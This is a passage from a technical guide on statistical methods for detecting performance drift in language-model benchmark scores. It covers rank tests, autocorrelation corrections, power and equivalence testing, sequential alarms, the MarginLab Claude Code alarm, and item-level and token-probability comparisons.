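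T(T − 1)(2T + 5)/18.

In the eight-point example from the section on standard errors, the later score is lower in 22 pairs, higher in 5 and equal in 1, so M = −17. After a small correction for the tie, the standard deviation of M is 8.0, so M is about 2.1 standard deviations below zero.

M measures the consistency of a change but not its size. Sen's slope, the median of the slopes between all pairs of readings, measures the size. For the eight scores it is −1 point a day, the same as the least-squares slope. If the last run had partly failed and scored 21 instead of 61, the least-squares slope would be −4.3, but Sen's slope would be only −1.9.

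Rank tests and Sen's slope work better than least squares when occasional extreme readings or strongly skewed noise would dominate the fitted line, as often happens with response times and answer lengths. Averages of ten answers are usually much closer to a normal distribution, so the advantage disappears. With exactly normal noise, the standard error of Sen's slope is about 2% larger than that of least squares. A rank test would therefore add little to the analysis of the GPT-4o series, except to check that a few odd readings did not produce the slope.

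Coarse scores cause a different problem, because many of them are tied. If an evaluator asks one pass/fail question per time point and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, about three quarters of all pairs of scores are tied, so the median slope is exactly zero despite the decline. Averaging the scores by day or week before calculating the slope reduces the number of ties.

Neither method can detect a symmetrical dip, because the falls in score cancel the later rises. The R package described in CRAN's *Non-Parametric Trend Tests and Change-Point Detection* also includes Pettitt's test, a rank-based search for a single break.

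### Rank tests with autocorrelation and cycles

Using ranks does not protect against autocorrelation. The variance formula for M assumes independence, so persistent errors make the test reject too often for the same reason as in least squares. Khaled Hamed and Ramachandra Rao proposed a correction in 1998. After removing the trend, the analyst calculates the autocorrelations r_j of the ranks and multiplies the variance of M by approximately

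1 + 2Σ(1 − j/T)³r_j.

To limit noise, the method includes only statistically significant autocorrelations. This works for river flows, where persistence is easy to see, but it suits noisy evaluation scores poorly. In the earlier example of a slow component hidden by sampling noise, the correction would usually leave out all the autocorrelations and multiply the variance by 1, when the correct factor is about 1.5.

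In *Techniques of trend analysis for monthly water quality data*, Hirsch, Slack and Smith (1982) developed the seasonal Kendall test for data with cycles. It compares each month only with the same month in other years, then adds up the results. For model scores with a weekly cycle, the test would compare Tuesday at noon only with other Tuesdays at noon. Twelve weeks of three-hourly scores give 66 pairs in each of 56 slots, or 3,696 in total. The median slope of those pairs is a seasonal version of Sen's slope. Any pattern that repeats exactly each week cancels out, as it does with slot indicators in a regression.

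The 1982 version of the test treats different seasons as independent. Hirsch and Slack (1984), in *A nonparametric trend test for seasonal data with serial dependence*, added a correction for dependence between them. In their simulations, the corrected test was robust to autocorrelation except under strong long-term persistence or in records of about five years or less. Without autocorrelation, it had less power than the simpler test. Using it on model scores would also require estimating the covariances of 1,540 pairs of slots from only twelve weeks of data.

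Running the Mann-Kendall test on weekly averages is simpler, and has the same strengths and weaknesses as fitting a line to them. Twelve complete weeks give 66 pairs of averages, and at least 48 of those pairs must change in the same direction for the trend to be significant at the 5% level.

### When the level wanders

A random walk is the extreme case of persistence. The expected score changes by a small random amount at each step and does not tend to return to its old level. This is plausible when a provider makes many small updates to the model behind a general name, some of which raise the score and some of which lower it. It is less plausible for a frozen snapshot.

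If each step has standard deviation s, a random walk moves by about s√T over T steps. The fitted total drift has a standard deviation of

s√(1.2T),

which grows as the study gets longer. Under stationary errors, by contrast, the standard error of total drift shrinks with 1/√T.

Suppose GPT-4o's expected score had followed a random walk that typically moved 2 points in three months. The movement would make up only about 1% of the variance in the series, yet a test with the simple standard error would report significant drift about 38% of the time. With S = 56 and a threshold adjusted for the long lag, it would still do so more than a quarter of the time. (These are reconstructions.)

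Whether these results count as false alarms depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A random walk produces lasting changes in the score, which count as drift. An evaluator who finds a significant slope can therefore be right to conclude that the model's score moved during the study, but wrong to conclude that the movement has a steady direction or will continue. That mistake is serious mainly when the evaluator wants to forecast next month's score or claim that a provider is steadily degrading a model.

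The evaluator can recognise a random walk by comparing weekly averages at increasing distances. The typical squared difference between two weeks keeps growing with distance under a random walk, but eventually levels off if the errors are stationary. In the 2-point example, the expected squared difference would be about twice as large for weeks eight apart as for neighbouring weeks, and in a year-long series it would be more than four times as large for weeks 26 apart as for neighbouring weeks. A three-month study usually cannot distinguish a random walk from stationary errors, because twelve weeks contain only four pairs that are eight weeks apart.

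Unit-root tests, the standard tests for a random walk, are unreliable here. When sampling noise dominates, a high score is usually followed by a lower one, which looks like a return to a fixed level, so the tests reject a random walk too often. Boldea and Hall also note that a series with a few large breaks can look like a random walk, and vice versa.

Several trend tests are valid in theory whether the errors are stationary or follow a random walk. These include the tests of Vogelsang and of Bunzel and Vogelsang. Casini and Perron describe another, by Pierre Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu, which estimates persistence from an autoregression and, if the estimate is close to 1, treats the errors as an exact random walk. David Harvey and colleagues combine a t-statistic from the scores with one from the changes between scores. But with methods like these, sampling noise can make a random walk look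 stationary, as it did in Bunzel and Vogelsang's simulations.

Testing only the changes between successive scores is safer. If the errors are a random walk, these changes are independent, so the evaluator can divide their average by its ordinary standard error. This would be useless on the three-hourly GPT-4o scores, because sampling noise alone would give the total change a standard error of about 3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Weekly averages reduce this standard error to about 0.05, but with twelve weeks, a significant result would still require a change of about 0.11 or 0.12.

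## What a non-significant trend shows

If a test can only detect changes of at least 11 or 12 points, its result will be "no significant drift" for almost any model, including one that is getting steadily worse. A non-significant result can mean that the model is stable or that the study was too noisy to detect drift, and you can't tell which from the p-value.

People often overlook this when they claim that two models perform equally well. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one stored at lower precision to save memory) matches its original. None of the sources had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as a match. Singh also remarks that no difference is detectable if the evaluation is small enough.

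Tschisgale and Wulff worded their result carefully, reporting "no statistical evidence for a systematic drift". To judge how stable GPT-4o was, a reader also needs to know the smallest drift the study would probably have detected and the range of drifts its data rule out.

### The drift a study could have detected

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a drift of a given size. A two-sided 5% test rejects when the estimated total drift is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift is exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates fall short of the threshold, so the power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true drift must exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Therefore

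detectable total drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

For 90% power the multiplier is 3.24.

In the GPT-4o study, the standard error would be 1.08 points on a 100-point scale if the noise were independent, but the published slope and t-statistic imply 1.43. The detectable drift is therefore 3.0 points with the first standard error and 4.0 with the second. The table shows reconstructed power values for other drifts.

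| True total drift over 88 days | Power if SE is 1.08 | Power if SE is 1.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 15% | 11% |
| 2 points | 45% | 29% |
| 3 points | 79% | 55% |
| 4 points | 96% | 80% |
| 5 points | more than 99% | 94% |

These figures are slightly optimistic because they use the normal threshold. Using a one-week lag and a threshold that allows for it raises the multiplier from 2.8 to about 3.1, and so raises the detectable drift by about a tenth.

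An evaluator should choose the drift of interest without looking at the fitted slope. Some programs report "observed power", the chance of detecting drift if the true drift equalled the fitted slope. For GPT-4o, observed power would be 17%. It is calculated from the t-statistic and is always low when the result is not significant, so it adds no information beyond the p-value.

### The drift the data rule out

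A confidence interval depends on the estimate as well as its standard error, so the slope's sign matters. Tschisgale and Wulff's text omits the minus sign, but the GPT-4o slope must be negative because the line on their chart starts at 0.6392, above the published mean of 0.632. Over 87.75 days, the slope gives a total drift of −1.45 points.

The estimate is −1.45 points with a standard error of 1.43, so the usual 95% interval is −1.45 ± 1.96 × 1.43, or −4.3 to +1.4 points. The threshold for a one-week lag is closer to 2.45 than to 1.96, and using 2.45 widens the interval to about −5.0 to +2.1. Both intervals are reconstructions. The study therefore rules out a fall of more than about 5 points and a rise of more than about 2.

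A fall of 2.9 points fits the data just as well as no drift, because both are 1.45 points from the estimate. If the trend continued for a year, the same data would be compatible with anything from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 9.

Charts can make scores look more stable than they are. Tschisgale and Wulff note that the weekly averages differ only marginally from the overall mean, but the vertical axis of their chart runs from 0.50 to 0.80, so a drift of 3 points would take up a tenth of its height.

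### Testing for stability directly

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a margin m, the smallest drift that would matter in practice. The null hypothesis is now that the total drift is at least m in one direction or the other, and the data have to reject it. The standard method is two one-sided tests, or TOST. One asks whether the drift is reliably above −m, and the other whether it is reliably below +m:

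(estimate + m)/SE > 1.645 and (m − estimate)/SE > 1.645.

The evaluator may conclude that the drift is smaller than the margin only if both inequalities hold, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and +m. A 90% interval is enough for a 5% test because the true drift cannot be both below −m and above +m, so only one of the two tests can wrongly pass.

For GPT-4o, the 90% interval runs from −3.8 to +0.9 points. With a margin of 3 points, the data easily rule out a rise that large, but the test for a fall that large gives (−1.45 + 3)/1.43 = 1.08, or p = 0.14. The study therefore does not show that the drift was smaller than 3 points. Even with the smaller standard error that assumes independent noise, the interval would still extend down to −3.2.

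A margin of 4 points just passes with the normal threshold. A one-week lag raises the multiplier for a 90% interval from 1.645 to about 2, which moves the lower end to about −4.3. A margin of 4 then fails, but a margin of 5 passes. These figures are also reconstructions. With a margin of 3 or 4 points, the study found neither drift nor stability.

A standard error that is too small makes a trend test more likely to indicate drift that isn't there, and an equivalence test more likely to indicate that a drifting model is stable. An unnecessarily large standard error makes both tests inconclusive, so a noisy study doesn't help an evaluator who needs to show stability.

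A drift can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, set an equivalence margin of 10 percentage points between the two languages. Ordinary significance tests found a difference for four models, but it was at most 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test.

### Choosing the margin

The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the slope, because anyone who already knows that the interval ends at −3.8 can pick a margin of 4 and report success. Tschisgale and Wulff did not set a margin, so the calculations above only illustrate the method.

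Researchers justify their margins in different ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and because human raters typically disagree by more than that. It also reports results for 5 and 7 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compares models with one another, uses 5 points because the two groups of models it distinguishes are 30 to 48 points apart.

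A margin based on standard deviations works badly for a score series. Single GPT-4o answers have a standard deviation of 26 points, which would give a margin of 5.2 points. Averages of ten answers have a standard deviation of 8.3, which would give a margin of 1.7. The study would pass with the first margin and fail with the second, although the drift users experience doesn't depend on how many answers the evaluator averages.

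It is better to base the margin on the decision that the scores will support. If a team is choosing between two models that are 5 points apart, a drift of 2 points in one of them would not change the order, so 2 points is a defensible margin. The margin also needs a time span, because a drift of three points in three months is four times as fast as the same drift over a year.

A small margin is expensive. If the model is truly stable, its estimated drift must land within m − 1.645 × SE of zero for the test to pass. The central 80% of a normal distribution extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so an 80% chance of passing requires

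m = (1.645 + 1.28) × SE = 2.93 × SE.

If scores varied only through sampling noise, at the level seen in the GPT-4o study, an evaluator would need about 7,700 queries over the 88 days for a margin of 3 points, 17,300 for 2 points and 69,000 for 1 point. These figures are a reconstruction. Tschisgale and Wulff collected 6,930 queries. Any slow movement in the model's scores would raise the number needed, and so would a small true drift, because it would use up part of the margin.

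Singh's planning tables for comparing two models use 0.84 where the formula above has 1.28. Two truly equivalent models then have a 60% chance of passing, not the stated 80%, because the estimate can be too high or too low. In one of Singh's examples, two compressed versions of a model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics questions. Singh calculates that a margin of 2 points would need 2,730 questions, but with 1.28 the number is about 3,780.

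The tables still show how much an evaluator gains by giving both models the same questions. Across 1,707 comparisons, this cut the typical number of questions needed from 7,722 to 1,855. A score series that reuses its questions gets the same kind of benefit.

### Fifteen days of GardenBench

GardenBench, the daily benchmark, shows how little a short series can rule out. It has 11 suites of pass/fail questions on everyday tasks, such as naming a bird in a photograph, decoding a cipher, or listing the stops between two stations on a transit map. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report 105 questions in one place and 102 in another, and the suites they list add up to 107. A model gets one attempt at each question and passes only if its answer matches the key exactly and arrives within five minutes. A full run across the models costs about $50.

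The August 2026 series covers 16 models from seven providers. Eleven are listed as daily, three as weekly and two as "bi-weekly". Cummins-Mburu and colleagues found no consistent trend, but they report that the daily fluctuations sometimes changed the ranking. They suggest that models may both improve and degrade after release.

Sampling noise could produce these fluctuations without any change in the models. A model's score is the average of its suite accuracies. If all the questions in a suite were equally hard, the variance of the suite's accuracy would be p(1 − p) divided by the number of questions. Applying this to the published accuracies gives a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points for the daily score of a strong model such as Kimi K3. The two DeepSeek models cannot process images, so they took only four suites with 35 questions in total, and the same calculation gives them 6 to 7 points.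 Cummins-Mburu and colleagues did find the largest fluctuations in the DeepSeek models. (The standard deviations are reconstructions, with the accuracies for three unlisted suites inferred from the overall averages.)

Changes in rank are weak evidence too. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 72%. With daily noise of 2 to 3.5 points in each score, the model with the higher average would still score lower on about four days in ten.

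With 15 daily runs, the standard error of the total drift is about 0.9 times the daily standard deviation. So few runs also require a Student's t threshold, which raises the smallest drift detectable with 80% power from 2.8 to about 3.0 standard errors. If the daily standard deviation is 3.5 points, the series can reliably reveal only drifts of about 9.5 points or more over two weeks. The models tested weekly have at most three runs each, and the slope of a line through three scores must be at least 12.7 standard errors from zero to be significant. The lack of a visible trend in charts of these scores is therefore very weak evidence against drifts of a few points.

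The daily standard deviation of 3.5 points is an upper limit, because some questions have the same result almost every day. The true value may be nearer 2 points, which would make the detectable drift about 5.4 points. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues could measure the noise from their own records by calculating each question's pass rate p over the 15 days and averaging p(1 − p) × 15/14 across the questions. Outsiders can't do this, because the data are private to keep the questions out of training sets.

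Asking every question ten times a day would divide the noise by √10 and bring the detectable drift down from 9.5 points to about 3, at roughly ten times the cost. The evaluator could spend less by repeating only the questions that the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails, since these cause all the noise. Each question should keep the same weight in the score however often the evaluator repeats it.

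One question in the suite that tests what models know about themselves, "What date is it today?", would need different treatment because its correct answer changes every day.

### How long a record has to be

Climate researchers have long had to decide how many years of measurements they need before a trend becomes visible. Weatherhead and colleagues give a formula for monthly data:

n = [(3.3σ/|ω|) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3).

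Here n is the length of the record in years, ω is the trend per year, σ is the standard deviation of the monthly noise, and φ is its correlation from one month to the next. They count a trend as real if it exceeds two standard errors, and they want a 90% chance of detecting it. The 3.3 is 2 + 1.28, rounded up.

The formula has no factor of √12 because the 12 months in a year cancel the 12 in the standard error of a slope. That factor returns when the evaluator runs a test once a day and measures the trend β in points per day:

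days = [(11.4σ/|β|) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3).

The number 11.4 is 3.3 × √12. The next table applies this version to a trend of 1 point per 30 days. The daily averages in the GPT-4o study would have a standard deviation of about 2.9 points if the noise were independent.

| Standard deviation of daily scores | φ = 0 | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 49 days | 60 days | 71 days |
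| 2 points | 78 days | 96 days | 112 days |
| 2.9 points (GPT-4o study) | 100 days | 122 days | 144 days |
| 3.5 points (GardenBench, upper limit) | 113 days | 139 days | 163 days |

Halving the noise takes four times as many queries but shortens the record needed to detect a trend by only 37%. Detecting a trend half as steep requires a record 59% longer.

The term with φ assumes AR(1) noise, so it can understate the effect of slow movement hidden under sampling noise. An evaluator with a better estimate of how much autocorrelation inflates the slope's variance can use it in place of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). In the GPT-4o study, the ratio of the two standard errors implies a variance inflation factor of about 1.75, which would lengthen the record from 100 to 121 days.

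An estimate of φ from a short pilot is unreliable. Weatherhead and colleagues calculate an approximate 95% interval by dividing and multiplying n by e^B, where

B = (4/(3√M)) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))

and M is the number of readings in the pilot. With two years of monthly ozone data from the Japanese station at Tateno, the formula gives 13.6 years but the interval runs from 9 to 20. A two-week pilot of daily model scores would do no better. If it gave φ = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the estimate of 139 days would have an interval from 85 to 226 days.

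A known interruption also lengthens the record needed to detect a trend. If an evaluator replaces the grader halfway through, the regression must include a separate term for the step in scores, which doubles the standard error of the slope and makes the required record about 59% longer. A replacement a quarter of the way through adds about 32%. Weatherhead and colleagues show that independent information about the size of the step, for example from running the old and new instruments side by side, avoids much of this increase. Regrading the stored answers with the new grader removes the step.

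## Testing every week and confirming an alarm

A hundred days is a long time to wait, so most evaluators look at their results as they arrive. If they run the trend test every week and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, their chance of a false alarm rises above 5%, because each test is another chance for noise alone to produce a p-value that low.

### How false alarms build up

Medical statisticians worked out the size of this problem in the 1970s, when doctors wanted to check clinical trials while patients were still enrolling. The middle column below, from the 1978 paper *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, covers repeated tests of one difference between averages as data accumulate. The last column is 1 − 0.95^k, for k independent series tested once each.

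| Number of 5% tests | One growing series | Independent series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |

The rate climbs more slowly for a growing series because each test reuses most of the data from the test before, but it never levels off. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* states that someone who keeps testing will eventually get p < 0.05 even if the true effect is zero.

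Slopes are worse than averages in this respect. The average after six weeks correlates at 0.71 with the average after twelve, but for slopes the correlation is only 0.35, so the second test is closer to independent of the first. Testing the slope at the end of every week from the second to the twelfth gives a false-alarm rate of nearly 30%, according to a reconstruction that assumes independent noise of known size.

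Testing many models or benchmarks at once has the same effect. GardenBench covers 16 models. If all of them were stable and their noise were independent, a 5% trend test on each would flag at least one 56% of the time. A team that follows ten models on five benchmarks should expect two or three false alarms every time it runs the tests.

### Planned looks

The simplest remedy is to decide in advance when to test and to divide the 5% false-alarm rate among those tests. In a twelve-week study, the evaluator might test after weeks 4, 8 and 12, and require p < 0.005 at the first two tests and p < 0.04 at the last. These thresholds add up to 0.05, so the overall false-alarm rate cannot exceed 5%. With the normal distribution, the final critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.05, which makes the smallest detectable drift about 3% larger.

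Early tests can detect only fast drift because the standard error of the slope per week is still large. It is 5.2 times as large after four weeks as after twelve, and 1.8 times as large after eight. Testing more often than every four weeks gains little.

The thresholds must also allow for the long lag in the standard error, which matters most at the early looks. The evaluator can simulate drift-free series of the full length, run the test on each at all three dates, and set the thresholds at the values that the absolute t-statistic exceeds in 0.5%, 0.5% and 4% of the series, respectively.

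### Thresholds that hold at any time

Sometimes nobody can say in advance when the results will be checked, as with a public dashboard that people can view daily. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, studied this problem in online experiments, where companies compare two versions of a website and watch the results live. They call ordinary p-values "wholly unreliable" under such monitoring and define always-valid p-values, which limit the false-alarm rate no matter when the user decides to stop.

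A confidence sequence does the same for intervals. It supplies an interval at every time point, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value at once. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives a version that is about as easy to use as an ordinary interval. For the average of n readings with standard deviation σ, its half-width is

σ × √(2(ng + 1)/(n²g) × ln(√(ng + 1)/α)),

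where α is 0.05 for a 95% sequence and g is a constant that the analyst sets beforehand to make the interval tightest around a chosen sample size. At that size the half-width is 3.0 standard errors, compared with 1.96 for a single test. It is 3.2 standard errors at ten times the chosen size and 3.8 at a tenth of it. (These multiples are calculated from the formula.)

Autocorrelation undermines the guarantee if σ describes only the scatter of single readings. If the variance of an average were underestimated by a factor of 1.75, the inflation estimated earlier for the GPT-4o slope, a half-width meant to be 3.0 standard errors would be only 2.3. The long-run variance must replace σ², and two papers from November 2026 show how. *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory* (2026) extends the sequences to autocorrelated series and proves that HAC estimates of the variance are accurate enough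 for them. Kutta and Shao (2026), in *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization*, avoid estimating the long-run variance. They scale the interval by how much the running estimates have varied, and start releasing intervals after an initial period, which must be long for the guarantee to hold.

Kutta and Shao's theory covers averages, quantiles and similar quantities in stationary series, but not slopes. An evaluator could apply it to weekly averages, which remove a fixed weekly cycle, and raise an alarm when the interval no longer contains a value agreed in advance. With one reading a week, however, the initial period would take up much of a three-month study.

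### Many series at once

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of series, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. With 50 series, each would need p < 0.001, so the tests would miss many real changes. A team that has time to investigate a few false alarms may prefer to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms.

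The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The analyst chooses an acceptable false-discovery rate q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than kq/m, and reports the first k series as changed. Suppose the smallest p-values from 50 series are 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0035 and 0.011, and the rest are above 0.1. With q = 10%, the first four cut-offs are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008, so the analyst reports three changes, compared with one under a Bonferroni correction at the 5% level.

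The procedure does not correct for repeated testing, so a team that runs it weekly should use p-values that remain valid at any time. Shared causes also make the number of alarms misleading. A fault in a grader could lower the scores in 30 series in the same week, and the procedure might count that one change as 30.

### Cumulative-sum alarms

Trend tests look back over a whole study. A cumulative-sum alarm is meant to run indefinitely and to react soon after a change. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the idea in 1954 for factory inspection, and a variant called the Page-Hinkley test is common in software that monitors data streams. To detect falling scores, it updates one number after each reading:

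G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + m_t − y_t − δ).

Here y_t is the new score, m_t is the average of all scores so far, and G starts at zero. A score below the average raises G, and the allowance δ lowers it slightly each time, so G keeps returning to zero when the scores vary only by ordinary scatter. The test raises an alarm when G exceeds a threshold λ. A second copy with the signs reversed detects rising scores.

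A common choice for δ is half the smallest lasting shift that matters. The threshold λ then determines how often false alarms occur. The estimated standard deviation of the GPT-4o study's daily averages is 2.9 points, so δ would be 1.45 to catch a fall of that size. Five days in a row at 4.4 points below average would then raise G from 0 to 14.75, just over a threshold of 14.5. The average waiting times below, for two settings of λ, come from a standard approximation.

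| λ | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a fall of 2.9 points |
|---|---|---|
| 11.6 points | 340 | 8 |
| 14.5 points | 940 | 10 |

Even mild autocorrelation makes false alarms much more frequent. If daily averages had an autocorrelation of 0.3, false alarms at λ = 14.5 would come every three to four months instead of every two and a half years (a reconstruction). A weekly cycle can also raise G over a bad weekend, so it is best to estimate a level for each day of the week beforehand and subtract it from the scores.

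The test detects gradual drift slowly because the running average follows the scores down. With a decline of 1 point every 30 days, the typical gap between the average and the latest score takes 87 days to exceed δ. If the evaluator replaces m_t with a fixed baseline, the gap takes 44 days to exceed δ, but an error in the baseline then acts like a permanent shift. The baseline was also the weak point in a widely discussed alarm about Claude Code.

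### MarginLab's alarm of January 2026

MarginLab publishes a tracker of coding agents. Every day it ran 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, through Claude Code. At the end of January 2026, the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% over 655 runs, against a baseline of 58%, and marked the fall as statistically significant. qwesr123 shared the tracker on a large online forum in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, which drew hundreds of comments.

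The tracker treated each run as an independent pass or fail. If the true earlier pass rate was exactly 58%, an average of 655 runs has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42/655), or 1.9 points. A fall of 4 points is then 2.07 standard errors, just past the threshold. But the 58% was also an average of a limited number of runs, which makes the difference between the two figures less certain. The table shows how the result depends on the number of baseline runs, using the rounded percentages.

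| Runs behind the 58% | Standard error of the fall | Fall in standard errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (baseline exact) | 1.9 points | 2.07 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 2.2 points | 1.79 | 0.07 |
| 655 | 2.7 points | 1.46 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 7.2 points | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The fall would be significant only with a baseline of more than 5,000 runs, which is over a hundred days of testing. All these figures are reconstructions. One commenter made the same objection, that MarginLab should have calculated an interval for the difference instead of checking whether the new value fell outside an interval around the old one. MarginLab seems to have continued this practice. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker later required a change of 2.3 points for significance at 1,400 runs. Comparing two samples of that size would require a larger change at any pass rate between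 11% and 89%.

Repeated testing weakens the claim further. The tracker tested daily, weekly and monthly pass rates and reported a significant difference if any of them showed one. Three weeks of daily tests alone would produce at least one false alarm 66% of the time.

MarginLab's evidence of a decline is stronger if it used the same 50 tasks every day, because the pass/fail formula then overstates the noise, as it does for GardenBench. If Claude Code passed half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 26% of the time, for an average of 58%, the standard errors would be 24% smaller. With a baseline of 655 runs, the fall would then be 1.92 standard errors (p = 0.055). The pass rates of individual tasks would show how much smaller the noise was. The published totals are consistent with a real decline but do not establish one.

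A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied in the discussion that a fault in the harness, the software around the model, had entered on January 26, and that Anthropic had rolled it back on January 28. The fault probably was not the main reason for the month's lower average, though many readers took the reply as confirmation of the alarm. Two days of testing are only 100 of the 655 runs. To lower the overall average by 4 points, the fault would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by 26 points, from 58% to 32%. Even if it affected three full days, the fall would have to be 17 or 18 points. Either fall would have exceeded the tracker's daily threshold of 14 points. A fault that lowered the pass rate by 10 points for two days would explain 1.5 points of the decline.

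A co-author of the original SWE-bench suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs would reduce the daily standard error from 7.0 points to 1.3 by the pass/fail formula. The tracker's operator put the cost of 50 tasks a day at $100 to $150 without a subscription, so 1,500 would cost at least $3,000. Other commenters recommended spreading the runs over the day, using several accounts in case Anthropic was testing different versions on different users, and running an open model as a control. These suggestions would help more with finding the cause of a change in scores than with reducing noise.

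### Confirming an alarm with fresh data

The estimated change that triggers an alarm tends to be larger than the true change, because alarms are more likely when noise adds to the real effect. If the true drift is one standard error, the estimates above +1.96 standard errors average 2.5. The data that triggered the alarm therefore can't confirm it. The evaluator should fix a sample size and the direction of the expected change, then collect a new sample. If the two samples are independent, noise alone will pass both 5% tests about once in 400 attempts.

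The new sample should cover at least a full week, so that a cycle or one bad afternoon doesn't decide the result. A negative result may mean either that the alarm was false or that a temporary fault has ended, so sampling should start soon after the alarm.

A confirmation test can be more sensitive than the trend test because it only has to compare two periods. Three methods for language models make this comparison using different kinds of data.

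### Comparing answers item by item

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test (1947). It uses pass/fail results on the same questions before and after the suspected change, and counts only the questions whose result changed. Let b be the number that went from pass to fail and c the number that went from fail to pass. If accuracy has not changed, each of these questions is equally likely to have gone either way, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

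Suppose 1,000 questions produce 60 new failures and 35 new passes, so accuracy falls by 2.5 points, say from 71% to 68.5%. If each of the 95 changed results were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 60 new failures would be about 0.7%. With N questions and a share f whose results change, the correct standard error for the change in accuracy is √(f/N), or just under 1 point here. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 2 points, and the same fall would look like noise.

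Results can flip even when the model stays the same. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero on 25,282 questions, then repeated the run unchanged, with different serving software, and on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results flipped, with no significant loss of accuracy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues found comparable rates, 2.8% and 7.0%, when they asked the same version of a model again.

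The smallest loss that Kübler and colleagues detected was 0.3 points. It came from storing part of a 70-billion-parameter model's working memory at lower precision, and they needed 20,282 questions to see it. A real loss of that size would reach significance in about 65% of such tests, and an 80% chance would take roughly 29,000 questions (both reconstructions). The number needed is about

6.2f/δ²,

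where δ is the loss of accuracy as a fraction. For a loss of 1 point with the same 4.2% flip rate, 2,600 questions are enough. A temperature of 1 is much less favourable. A question that the model passes 70% of the time will flip in 42% of repeats without any change in the model, and detecting a 1-point loss would take 26,000 such questions.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces this noise. For scores that are not pass or fail, Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. It randomly swaps the "before" and "after" scores of each question many times and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the observed one. They also suggest dropping questions that never flip. In their trial on a large knowledge benchmark, removing almost half of the questions kept 89% of the flips between the original model and one compressed version.

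They offer three ways to combine results from several benchmarks. Pooling all the flips works best when a change hurts every benchmark a little, and looking for the largest standardized drop works best when it hurts only one. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values, is a compromise between the two. Raising an alarm when any of the three is significant at 5% can make the false-alarm rate as high as 15%, although it was lower in their simulations.

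A compressed model can flip many results without getting worse. One compressed version of the 8B model flipped 8.7% of the results and scored slightly higher than the original, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.8 points. Even a significant fall in accuracy may come from the serving software rather than the model. A compressed 70B model fell from 57% to 18%, apparently because of a bug there, since a spot check with other software showed a much smaller drop.

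McNemar's test cannot be used on the GPT-4o series because that series has only one question. The test also treats questions as independent, so a temporary fault that affects a whole run can still produce a false alarm. Spreading each run over a week reduces that risk.

### Tracking token probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues' method, which detected no abrupt change in the GPT-4o snapshot, compares the log probabilities of possible first tokens in two periods. It averages each token's log probabilities within each period, then uses the mean absolute difference between the two periods' averages as the test statistic.

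The method needs a provider that reveals log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. The method also needs a record from before the alarm, which nobody can collect afterwards. Hourly monitoring costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, so an evaluator can reasonably start it on the first day of a study. However, providers can change their rules during the study. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, though not through its own interface.

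To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models. Their method could reliably detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, and the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights. A test based on 100 algebra questions could detect the removal of weights only when it reached about 6%. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a technique that makes much smaller changes to the weights, was hard to detect with any method. For real services, they raised the alarm threshold to 12 standard deviations above the recent average to avoid false alarms, so their method was less sensitive there than in their laboratory tests.

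This method is so sensitive that it detects many changes no user would notice. A new kernel, different hardware or one step of training can shift the probabilities without making answers better or worse. At the provider Chutes, the tokens once changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The method can also miss changes that matter. If a provider shortened replies by favouring the token that ends them, the first token might not change. An evaluator can therefore use a detection to decide when to check a model, but still needs scores to find out whether quality fell.

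### Comparing distributions of behaviour

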